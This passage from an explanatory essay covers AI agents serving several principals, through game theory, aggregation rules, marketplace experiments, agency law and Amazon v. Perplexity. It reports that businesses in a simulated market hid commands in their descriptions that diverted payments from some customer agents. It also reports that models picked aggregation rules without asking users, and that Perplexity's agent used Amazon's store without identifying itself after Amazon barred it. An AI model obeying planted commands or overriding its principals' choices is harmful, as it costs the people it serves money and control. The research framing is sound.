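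This is a point in favour of strict priority orders. If Ana's wishes always prevail, she has no reason to lie and the others cannot gain by lying. The other ways to remove the incentive to lie all have limits. A majority vote between two options works, but somebody has to choose the two. Single-peaked preferences are also enough, where people have them, and payments can make honesty worthwhile if the principals are willing to pay.

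Deciding by lottery can remove the incentive to lie, but it can also miss a better plan. Gibbard showed in 1978 that a lottery that never rewards lying must be a mix of rules that consider only two outcomes and rules that leave the decision to one person. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide whether Ana or Ben chooses the heating plan. Ana would choose X and Ben would choose Z, so on average she gets 7 and he gets 2.5. Plan Y would give Ana the same and Ben more, but neither of them would choose it.

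The theorem shows only that a principal can sometimes gain by lying. To do so, the principal has to predict the other reports and work out the best response to them. Most tenants would not bother, but their AI agents might. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents built on language models in two matching procedures that do not guarantee honesty. In one, the Boston mechanism, agents that misreported their preferences, with full information about everyone's preferences, got more desirable partners than honesty would have brought them. In the other, which is harder to exploit, misreporting often left them worse off.

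Groups that exaggerate their ratings to steer a model's training pose the same problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a weaker goal than complete honesty. Raters may have some incentive to misreport, but that incentive must stay within a set limit. This is probably a more realistic target for a shared agent.

### Learning from what people do

An agent might avoid false reports by watching how its principals behave. In an assistance game, a robot acts for a person without knowing what she wants, and learns it from her actions. She benefits from teaching it well, because it is trying to give her what she wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this model to several people with different aims. The robot tries to maximise some aggregate of their rewards, usually the sum, while each person cares only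 about her own. Yang and colleagues cite this work for the setting that Muses-Bench tests.

People still have an incentive to mislead a robot that learns from their demonstrations, because each demonstration works like a vote. When people care little about the demonstrations themselves, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies, so a robot whose choices involve no randomness can rule out manipulation only by limiting itself to two possible courses of action or by letting one person decide.

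Working out how to mislead the robot is not hard either. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) consider a common learning method in which the robot matches the average features of all the demonstrations. To bring the average to a target, a person should multiply the target by the number of people, subtract the total of everyone else's demonstrations, and demonstrate the result, as Dora did when she calculated 2 × 22 − 16 = 28. The researchers give an algorithm that quickly finds the best misleading demonstration, even in more complicated tasks. They compare this kind of exaggeration to what happened to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught Tay to make racist remarks, partly by sending it extreme messages.

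Both papers address this problem by giving people a stake in their own demonstrations. The earlier one uses a "bandit" setting, named after slot machines, in which people take turns choosing among several options and receive the reward from each choice. The robot sees the choices but not the rewards, and then makes a choice for everyone. Suppose Carla's favourite option is worth 0.6 to her, her second favourite is worth 0.4, and she has 30 turns before the robot acts once. Each misleading choice gives her at least 0.2 less than her favourite would, so if she made more than three, she would give up over 0.6 in total. The robot's one action can't be worth more than 0.6 to her, so she has no reason to mislead it more than three times.

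Fickinger and colleagues call an arrangement "collegial" when people earn enough of their reward through their own actions. Let β be the weight a person gives to the direct results of her demonstration relative to the results of what the robot does afterwards. If all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and β is greater than M, nobody gains by misleading the robot, whatever method it uses to learn. In a one-step task, a person who misleads the robot loses at least one unit of direct reward, weighted by β, and can gain at most M from the robot's action. If rewards need not be whole numbers, β has to exceed M divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best and next-best reward.

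These conditions are hard to meet. With rewards of up to 10 and a smallest gap of 0.1, the demonstration would have to matter more than 100 times as much as everything the robot did later. In a test on a simple grid, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100. People usually want a shared agent for the work it will do after it has learned their wishes, so β will often be small. For example, Carla might accept a week at 28 degrees to get the temperature she wants for the next ten years.

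Smaller values of β still reduce the incentive to vote dishonestly. For example, say Carla and two others choose among three options by plurality, with ties broken at random. The options are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to Carla, and the other two vote for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth one-third to her on average, while voting for her second choice gets her 0.4. If she also receives what she votes for, with β equal to 1, she gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 by voting honestly and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 by voting for her second choice. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, over all possible preferences of this kind, the share open to manipulation falls from one-third to one-ninth.

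Even honest demonstrations don't give the robot enough information to maximise the sum. If three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ana and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Ben, the middle one has the highest total, but each of them would demonstrate their favourite instead. Both papers propose that the robot reward each person only once for a given option, so that people work through the options in order of preference. In the worst case, the ratio of the best possible total to the total this method achieves grows no faster than √(M log M), where M is now the number of options. The earlier paper also assumes that each person's utilities have the same total, so it makes no progress beyond Harsanyi on how to compare Ana's gains with Ben's.

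### Which rule do language models use?

When nobody specifies a rule for combining users' preferences, the model that runs a shared agent in effect chooses one. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. In each of 1,200 main cases, two users had rated five options, and the option with the highest total rating differed from the one that was best for the less satisfied user. Half the cases used random ratings and half used real film ratings. In one case, one user gave option C a 1 and the other gave it a 9, while both gave option D a 4. When the models could choose how to combine the ratings, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D.

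When the prompt did not say who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models recommended an option without asking in 93 to 98% of cases. With random ratings, GPT's choice matched the sum rule 95.5% of the time, Qwen's 59.2% and Claude's 43.9%. With film ratings, GPT's figure fell to 55.6% and Claude's to 26.9%. Repeating an identical prompt changed the choice in 8 to 20% of cases, so these figures do not describe fixed policies. All three models applied both rules perfectly when told which to use, so their choices were not due to an inability to apply them.

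The models behaved very differently when the users said that they would decide how to trade off their preferences. In the 1,200 cases where the rules disagreed, Claude and Qwen never chose for the users, and GPT did so once. The models almost always explained which option each rule favoured and asked which one the users wanted. A simple instruction from an operator can therefore get a model to raise the question, at least when there are two users with numerical ratings. Without that instruction, the users may not realise there was a choice to make. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to recognise when people's stated preferences do not settle what to do, and warns that they can present a consensus that does not exist.

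The model could also pick a rule for each group. In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile had a language model predict how fair, satisfying and consensual each rule's recommendation would seem, and then use the best rule. It picked the sum in 6 of 16 cases. When a group was split into coalitions, people saw more consensus in the model's recommendations than in those the sum would have given. That is useful for choosing a film, but in a dispute over money or heating, a recommendation that looks like a consensus could make it harder for the losing side to object.

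A model's general ability is a poor guide to how it will divide things up. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 models on allocating welfare. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led a popular chatbot ranking at the time, came 19th, and GPT-5 came last. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and any such ranking depends on a standard of good allocation that principals may dispute.

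Asking the principals to choose the rule is better than choosing it for them, but they may then disagree about the rule instead of the plan. Ana and Ben can see from the table that she does best under the sum and he does best under the worst-off rule. They are more likely to agree if they choose a rule before they know which plans will be available, because neither can then be sure whom it will favour.

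## Is it enough for each principal to have its own loyal agent?

Two agents can each be perfectly loyal and still leave both of their principals worse off. If one agent can't please both Ana and Carla, giving each of them her own would remove the need for an aggregation rule. People often handle opposed interests this way, as when the buyer and the seller of a house hire different lawyers.

Suppose two firms' agents use the same server, and each agent can either hold back or flood it with requests. The table shows the firms' payoffs for each combination, with firm 1's first.

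| | Agent 2 holds back | Agent 2 floods |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent 1 floods | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If agent 2 holds back, agent 1 gets its firm 4 by flooding and 3 by holding back. If agent 2 floods, agent 1 gets its firm 2 by flooding and 1 by holding back. A loyal agent 1 therefore floods either way, and so does a loyal agent 2. Each firm gets 2, when it would have got 3 if both agents had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though neither agent has disobeyed or misunderstood its principal or made a mistake.

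The loss can be much larger. Suppose each firm gets 99 if both agents hold back and 1 if both flood, but if only one floods, its firm gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Loyal agents still both flood, because flooding is better for an agent's own firm whatever the other agent does. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) use a dilemma of this kind to prove that loyal, competent agents can leave their principals worse off by almost the whole difference between the best and worst payoffs.

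### Control and cooperation

In one model, called a delegation game, each principal hands every decision to one agent. The model has two sets of payoffs, one for what the agents are trying to achieve and one for what the principals get. It separates failures of control, when an agent does not serve its principal, from failures of cooperation, when the agents do not work well together. Either kind can come from a lack of alignment or a lack of capability, so the model has four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

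Their example has two self-driving cars, each of which can take the motorway or a beach road. The cars' scores and the passengers' payoffs are:

| Car 1's route | Car 2's route | Cars' scores | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway | Beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach | Motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach | Beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car scores higher on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it. The passengers get a total of 5, but they would have got 10 if car 1 had taken the beach road, which its passenger likes.

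**Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. In the example, both sets of payoffs are first rescaled to run from −1 to 1, since they may use different scales. The alignment score is then 1 minus half the largest difference between agent and principal on any outcome. For car 1, that outcome is "beach, motorway", where the car's rescaled payoff is −1/3 and its passenger's is 1. The difference is 4/3, so car 1's alignment is 1/3. Car 2's is 5/6. The general definition allows other ways of measuring the difference, but identical preferences always score 1.

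**Individual capability** is how well an agent pursues its own aims, given what the other agents do. If an agent could score anything from 0 to 10 and gets 7, its capability is 0.7. A highly capable agent may be no use to its principal if it has the wrong aims.

**Collective alignment** is how close each agent's preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest total for the group. Agents with stronger preferences count for more. The two cars have a collective alignment of 1/3, because each wants the motorway to itself.

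**Collective capability** is how far the agents can improve on the worst equilibrium by working together. The cars' only equilibrium has a total score of 6, and their best possible total is 8. If the cars make no individual mistakes and can always reach at least 7, their collective capability is 0.5, because 7 is halfway between 6 and 8. The value is the same whether they do this through promises, conversation or a traffic rule.

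### How much can the principals lose?

Sourbut and colleagues define the principals' loss as the difference between the best average payoff they could have had and the one they got. They prove that it is no greater than

(4K/n) · Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r · [(w₀ − w₁) + (1 − CC)(w₂ − w₀)] + R.

The first term is the loss from agents whose preferences differ from their principals'. There are n principals, IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, and mᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences. K is a constant that depends on how one measures differences in preferences.

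The bracket is the agents' loss by their own standards, which is the loss from individual mistakes plus the loss from failing to cooperate, and r converts it from agents' scores into principals' payoffs. The best average score the agents could reach is w₂. The worst equilibrium would give them w₀ if they made no mistakes and w₁ with the mistakes they do make. CC is their collective capability.

The remainder, R, arises when the agents' scores convert into their principals' payoffs at different rates. Suppose Ana's agent scores two points for each unit of her comfort and Ben's scores one point for each unit of his. Each agent is perfectly aligned with its own principal, but if the two cooperate to maximise their total points, they will favour Ana. Perfect alignment and capability guarantee only that the principals reach the Pareto frontier. Where on the frontier they end up depends on how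 the agents weigh one principal's gain against another's, which is the problem Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

Collective alignment limits how good the best available outcome can be. Each car's ideal score is 6, but the highest average they can reach is 4. Another bound in the same paper limits this shortfall to K times the average strength of the agents' preferences times (1 − collective alignment). For the cars, that is 1 × 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals their shortfall.

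Having almost the same preferences is not enough either. In a game called the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and each principal receives the lower number in dollars. If the numbers differ, the principal whose agent named the lower one gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less. If both agents said 100, their principals would each get $100. But an agent could then get its principal $101 by saying 99, the other could respond with 98, and the only equilibrium is for both to say 2. In Sourbut and colleagues' version of this game, as the number of options grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the loss approaches the whole range of payoffs.

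They also ran simulations on random tables of payoffs. In the main test, they held three of the measures at 0.9, varied the fourth, and generated 25 games of about ten outcomes at each step. The principals did better on average as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in such small games. The same pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the bound was much looser. The simulations included no AI systems, so they show how the measures behave but not how well real agents score on them.

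Scoring real agents would be hard. In a separate test on 100 random games, Sourbut and colleagues found alignment much easier to estimate than capability from a sample of outcomes. If a pair of agents always reaches the same mediocre deal, an observer can't tell whether a better one was possible.

### When a principal gains from a disloyal agent

The model takes each principal's agent as given, but in practice principals choose their agents and write their instructions. Sometimes a principal does better by giving her agent aims that differ from her own. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers analysed it in 1985, and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studies owners of competing firms who write incentive contracts for their managers.

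Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 12 minus their total output. If each agent seeks only its own firm's profit, each produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each firm earns 16.

Now suppose firm 1 tells its agent to count every unit sold as worth 3 more than its price. This leads the agent to sell more, and firm 2's agent, informed of this, cuts its own output to limit the fall in price. Firm 1 produces 6 units and firm 2 produces 3, so the price is 3 and the profits are 18 and 9. Firm 1 has gained by making its agent less loyal to its profits. Because the agent is an AI system, the "reward" is only an instruction, and firm 1 pays nothing for it.

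Firm 2 can do the same. If each firm chooses the best reward given the other's, both choose 2.4, and both end up worse off than when they started:

| Reward per unit | Outputs | Price | Profits | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 |
| 3 at firm 1 only | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 | 40.5 |
| 2.4 at both firms | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 | 46.08 |

A choice between a reward of 2.4 and none is another prisoner's dilemma for the firms. If only one of them uses the reward, it earns 17.92 and the other earns 10.24, so each is better off using it whatever the other does. When both use it, the buyers gain 14.08, measured as the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid. This is more than the firms' combined loss of 8.96, so whether the result is worse depends on whose welfare counts. It is a failure of cooperation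 if only the principals count, but a competition authority would probably welcome it.

The effect reverses when firms compete on price. Fershtman and Judd find that owners whose firms sell similar but not identical products reward managers for each sale by less than the profit it brings in. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each firm's sales equal 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Profit-seeking agents charge 4 and earn 32 each. If each owner tells its agent to treat every sale as costing about 0.55, the agents charge about 4.36 and the firms earn about 33.3 each, at the buyers' expense. Sklivas (1987) likewise found that the incentives owners choose make firms behave more like perfect competitors when they compete on quantity and more like colluders when they compete on price.

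This tactic works only if the other side knows about the instruction. If firm 1 secretly rewards its agent at 3 a unit and firm 2's agent keeps producing 4, firm 1's agent produces 5.5 and the price falls to 2.5. Firm 1 then earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would have earned with a loyal agent. A principal who can rewrite her agent's prompt at any time may find it hard to convince anyone that she won't. A published prompt that she can't change would be more convincing, so making agents more transparent could also make this tactic more common.

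The same temptation exists in bargaining. Carla could tell her agent never to accept less than 23 degrees, and make sure Ana's agent knows. If Ana has already told hers never to accept more than 20, the agents can't agree on a temperature.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Principals can escape an ordinary prisoner's dilemma if they can see each other's instructions and their agents must follow them. Each firm tells its agent to hold back if the other agent has this same instruction, and otherwise to flood the server. Neither firm can then gain by giving a different instruction. Both know they would otherwise get 2 each, so they can easily see that 3 each is better.

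Agreeing on a compromise is harder when the principals can't predict what their agents would otherwise do. Carla and Ana may each expect the other's agent to give way, and then each will turn down a compromise that the other thinks fair. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for instructions that leave every principal at least as well off as they would have been without them, whatever the agents would have done.

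The main example is a dispute between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, over a desert with oil beneath it. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or refrain. A country with an army can invade one without, so both would normally send armies, and if both demand the desert, they go to war. The countries instead tell their commissions to send no army, but to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as a war. In the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

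| Who demands the desert | With armies | Without armies, as the commissions are told to value it | Without armies, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland only | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bobbesia only | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. The only difference is that each country now gets 1 instead of −3 if both demand the desert. Neither country has to forecast how likely that is or accept a smaller share of the desert. If each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is one equilibrium of the game, each country's average payoff would rise from 0.75 to 1.

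This works only under several conditions:

- The instructions must be binding, and each must take effect only if the other country gives the matching one. Otherwise, a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour and get 5.
- The agents must never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the others do, and removing such options must not change how they play.
- The agents must play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.
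- The agents must not be able to make further binding commitments of their own or pass the decision to somebody else.

The third condition is the most doubtful for agents built on language models. Laddha and colleagues found that changing the order of two instructions could change which one a model followed, so a model may well react differently to "war" and "pretend this is a war". If Aliceland's agent made more demands because it knew that no real war could follow, Bobbesia might get 1 where it would otherwise have got 2, and the improvement would no longer be safe. Researchers could test this by giving a model many pairs of equivalent games and counting how often its choices match.

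Sometimes only one principal needs to make a commitment. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource that robot 2 manages. Robot 1 always gains by stealing from it, so robot 2 restricts access, which slows both robots down. The robots must also choose between two projects, and their owners prefer different ones. Robot 1's owner forbids it to steal and adjusts how it values the projects so that the choice between them has the same structure as before. Robot 2's best response is then to allow free access, and each owner's payoff rises by at least 1 whichever projects the robots choose.

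Later work widens the range of possible agreements. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the principals submit computer programs that "renegotiate". The programs work out what would have happened by default and, if that outcome is wasteful, replace it with one that is better for everyone. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), the agents play a "token game" that has no consequences of its own. The principals commit in advance to a real action for each result, and may add payments between themselves.

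One of their examples is a version of Chicken, where each player can dare or swerve and both lose 9 if both dare. If only the first player dares, the payoffs are 5 and 1. The second player could also concede, which would give the first 8 and the second nothing, so the second would never do so without a payment. With payments, when the token game ends with the first daring and the second swerving, the second concedes in reality and the first pays 3, so the payoffs are 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Similar arrangements improve the other results, and the loss when both dare shrinks from 9 each to 2 each.

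The principals can even sell some of the risk to an outsider. In a simpler version of Chicken, the two players' payoffs total −18 if both dare and 6 otherwise. The players agree that if both dare in the token game, they will really choose an outcome worth 6 and pay the outsider 24, which leaves them exactly as badly off as a real collision would. They sell the outsider the right to that payment beforehand. If each player dares one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and the players split the price. They are better off by that amount whatever happens, and their agents have the same reasons to avoid a collision as before.

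Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested most of these methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common and larger on average. It also tended to make choosing among them harder, because the players could divide the gains in many ways. This disagreement is less dangerous than the original one, because players who can't agree on an improvement just play the original game. But they still need a way to make their commitments binding, and loyalty alone doesn't give Ana's and Carla's agents one.

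### A market run by Claude

Game theory shows what can happen when both sides have agents, and two experiments suggest what happens in practice, at least with models that were current in late 2025.

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price and in what style. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting their principals again. In the market whose deals people carried out, more than 500 items were listed and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

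Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. Participants learned of this difference only after filling in a survey.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price, which was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one market, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38 in another.

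The price differences came at the other side's expense, because every extra dollar for a seller is a dollar less for the buyer. The extra deals are harder to interpret. A voluntary sale should benefit both parties, so Opus created value if it found trades that Haiku would have missed. But it may also have reached good trades before the Haiku agents did. A market with only Haiku agents would have helped to separate these explanations, but Anthropic didn't run one. Anthropic also warns that the deals were not a random sample, so Opus's apparent skill at haggling may partly be skill at finding good opportunities.

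The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06 on average, and people with Opus agents rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. A principal may not know that her agent's model is weaker, and can't easily make up for it with tougher instructions.

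The participants were colleagues trading small items, and some had told their agents to be nice. All the agents were Claude models. Strangers with more at stake might behave differently.

### Customers and restaurants

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market of the same name, in which customers and businesses have opposed interests over price. In the main experiments, agents for 100 invented customers dealt with agents for 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent had to search, ask questions, compare offers and pay.

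The researchers valued a complete order at twice the average price of its items, and an incomplete one at nothing. Suppose the items a customer wants cost $20 in total at average prices. If her agent buys them all for $18 at a restaurant with the extras she wants, she gains 40 − 18 = $22. If the restaurant lacks one of those extras, such as outdoor seating, she loses $18, but the restaurant still gets paid. A lower price only moves money from the restaurant to the customer, while a better match creates value for the customer without taking anything from the restaurant.

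Under realistic search conditions, the stronger models did better for customers than picking at random among restaurants with the right dishes or picking the cheapest of them. When the agents started with the three best matches, some came close to the best possible result. But in the restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

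The agents were also too quick to accept an offer. GPT-4o accepted the first proposal it received 100% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 93% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Businesses in such a market would have much more reason to spend money on replying faster than on improving their food.

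Some businesses could also profit directly from a customer's weak agent. In the experiments, businesses invented awards and reviews, or hid commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, the hidden commands diverted every payment to the dishonest business. This hurt both customers and honest businesses, and the honest businesses could not protect themselves by improving their own agents.

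Microsoft mainly measured customers' total gain, so its results are weaker evidence on whether a customer's stronger agent takes money from businesses. *Project Deal* gives more direct evidence, and its figures suggest another prisoner's dilemma. A seller who upgrades from Haiku to Opus receives about $2.68 more per item, and a buyer who does the same pays $2.45 less. If both upgrade, the price of a given item changes by only about 23 cents, but both may have to pay for the better model. Neither can safely refuse to upgrade, since the other would then gain at her expense. Unless the stronger agents also find better trades, the company that sells the models may be the only one to benefit.

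## What does the law require when principals or site owners disagree?

Courts had to decide what human agents with divided loyalties owed to whom long before anyone sold one AI model to two rivals. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, set out the American rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006). The Restatement is not law, but courts often follow it, and Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls it the most authoritative text on the subject.

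Under the Restatement's definition, an agency relationship arises when the principal agrees that the agent will act for her and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, which means the agent must put her interests before his own in everything he does for her.

### One human agent with several principals

Two or more people can appoint one agent for the same matter, and the Restatement calls them co-principals. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla jointly hire a human manager and tell him to keep their building at 20 degrees. He owes duties to all three, including a duty to follow their lawful instructions. If Carla alone then tells him to raise the temperature to 24, he can't obey her without disobeying their joint instruction. An agent has authority to do only what he reasonably believes his principals want, and the manager has no reason to think that Ana and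 Ben have changed their minds. He should therefore keep the building at 20 degrees or ask all three.

The tenants could avoid the problem by agreeing beforehand that one of them, or a majority, will give the manager orders. If they never agreed on a temperature or on who decides, agency law has no formula for choosing the temperature.

The rules are stricter when the principals are on opposite sides of a deal. Section 8.03 of the Restatement forbids an agent to deal with his principal on behalf of an adverse party, and section 8.04 forbids him to help her competitors while he works for her. She can consent to either, but her consent is valid only if the agent acts in good faith, deals with her fairly and tells her every fact he should know would affect her judgement, unless she already knows it or has said she doesn't want to. Her consent must also cover a particular transaction, or a type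 of transaction she could expect in the ordinary course of his work, so a general waiver of loyalty is not enough. An agent who acts for both sides of a deal must tell each of them about the other.

Suppose, for example, that one broker in a house sale acts for both the seller, who would accept $480,000, and the buyer, who would pay $520,000, and each has told him so. Loyalty to either client would mean revealing the other's limit. California lets a broker act for both if they consent, but he may not reveal either client's limit without that client's permission. He can still arrange viewings and draw up the papers, but neither client has an adviser who will bargain hard for them. Colorado and Florida don't allow this kind of dual agency in house sales, though a broker there can help both sides in a more limited role.

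Agency law limits what the broker may do for each client and requires him to disclose the conflict, so that the clients can decide whether to keep him. It doesn't set a price between $480,000 and $520,000, as an aggregation rule would.

### What an agent owes to outsiders

An agent also has duties to people he does not serve. If he defrauds or injures somebody, he is liable even if he was following orders. When he claims to act for a principal, he guarantees that he has the authority, and if he lacks it, the other party can recover its losses from him. But he owes outsiders no loyalty, so a buyer's agent may keep quiet about how much the buyer would pay.

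Whether a contract binds an agent personally depends on what the other party knew. If a seller knows who the agent's principal is, the contract normally binds only the seller and the principal. If the seller does not know that there is a principal, it binds the agent too. Keeping the principal secret is usually lawful. In the 1960s, Disney bought land for its Florida resort through companies with unfamiliar names, because the sellers would have asked for more if they had known Disney was buying. However, a seller can cancel the contract if the agent falsely denied acting for anyone and knew that the seller would have refused to deal with the principal.

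### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Kolt applies both the economics and the law of agency to AI. In one of his examples, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It isn't obvious whether the agent may use any website, how often it must report back, whether it may pass work to other agents, or who should pay if it harms someone. Agency law answers these questions for human agents, but Kolt doubts that the usual ways of making an agent comply will work on AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and their speed and scale make them hard to monitor.

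*AI Agents and the Law*, by Riedl and Desai, finds a close match between agency law and AI development on the question of authority. Suppose a principal wants a document delivered by 10 the next morning and allows her human agent to spend up to $100. He may choose a $95 courier over a $75 one if he has good reason to think it more reliable, but if he spends $150, he has to pay the extra $50 himself. AI developers also face incomplete instructions and train models to fill the gaps sensibly, but an AI agent that overspends can't pay back the $50.

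Riedl and Desai also argue that the usual aims of this training, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, leave out two requirements of agency law, which are loyalty to the principal and disclosure to the people the agent deals with. Those people need to know whom they are doing business with and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

An AI agent has no money, nobody can sue it, and it can't agree to serve anyone, as the Restatement's definition requires. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Nearly every American state also has a statute that lets programs make binding contracts even if no person has looked at the terms, so a user may have to pay for whatever her agent orders. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its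 own words. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and made the airline pay.

One model can also serve many rivals at once. A person who bargained for both the buyer and the seller would be a dual agent. In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude bargained for both sides of every sale, though a separate copy acted for each person. It is unclear whether the two copies in a sale should count as one agent or two in law.

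The closest human comparison may be *Horiike v. Coldwell Banker* (2016), in which two salespeople from the same brokerage represented the buyer and the seller of a Malibu house. The seller's salesman had advertised about 15,000 square feet of living space, although public records suggested much less. The California Supreme Court held that he owed the buyer the same duty as the brokerage did to find out and disclose facts affecting the house's value, so assigning a different salesperson to each side had not removed the conflict.

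The court was interpreting a Californian statute about brokers, so the ruling does not settle any question about AI. Copies of a model also differ from two colleagues because they may share neither client information nor a commission. But they share their training, so if a developer trained the model to favour certain sellers, keeping the copies' conversations separate would not protect a buyer.

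### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent that shops for its user has to use a website whose owner may not want it there. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, tested whether the user's permission is enough.

Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of her browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet came out in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. The Assistant used the store anyway, without sending the label (a "user-agent string") that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

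Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. According to Mondaq, she also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained.

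Chesney relied on Facebook's 2016 case against Power Ventures, a company that collected people's contacts from several social networks and sent promotional messages through Facebook. The judges used the example of a safe-deposit box. A customer can lend a friend her key, but if the bank has banned the friend from the building, he needs the bank's permission as well as hers. On this view, an agent needs permission from both the user and the site.

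The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, set the injunction aside on 4 August 2026. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the three judges that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The federal Act punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is only a tool. The user's browser, rather than Perplexity's servers, communicated directly with Amazon's servers, so the user accessed the store with the Assistant's help. The court therefore did not need to consider whether Perplexity had authorisation.

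Power Ventures did not settle the question of access, because the judges there had assumed access without discussing it. Smith also relied on the rule that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. He worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity. He also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, because only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

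The ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on how the Act applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court ruled narrowly, leaving open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws and whether a company could control its agent so closely that the company itself gained access. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with its users.

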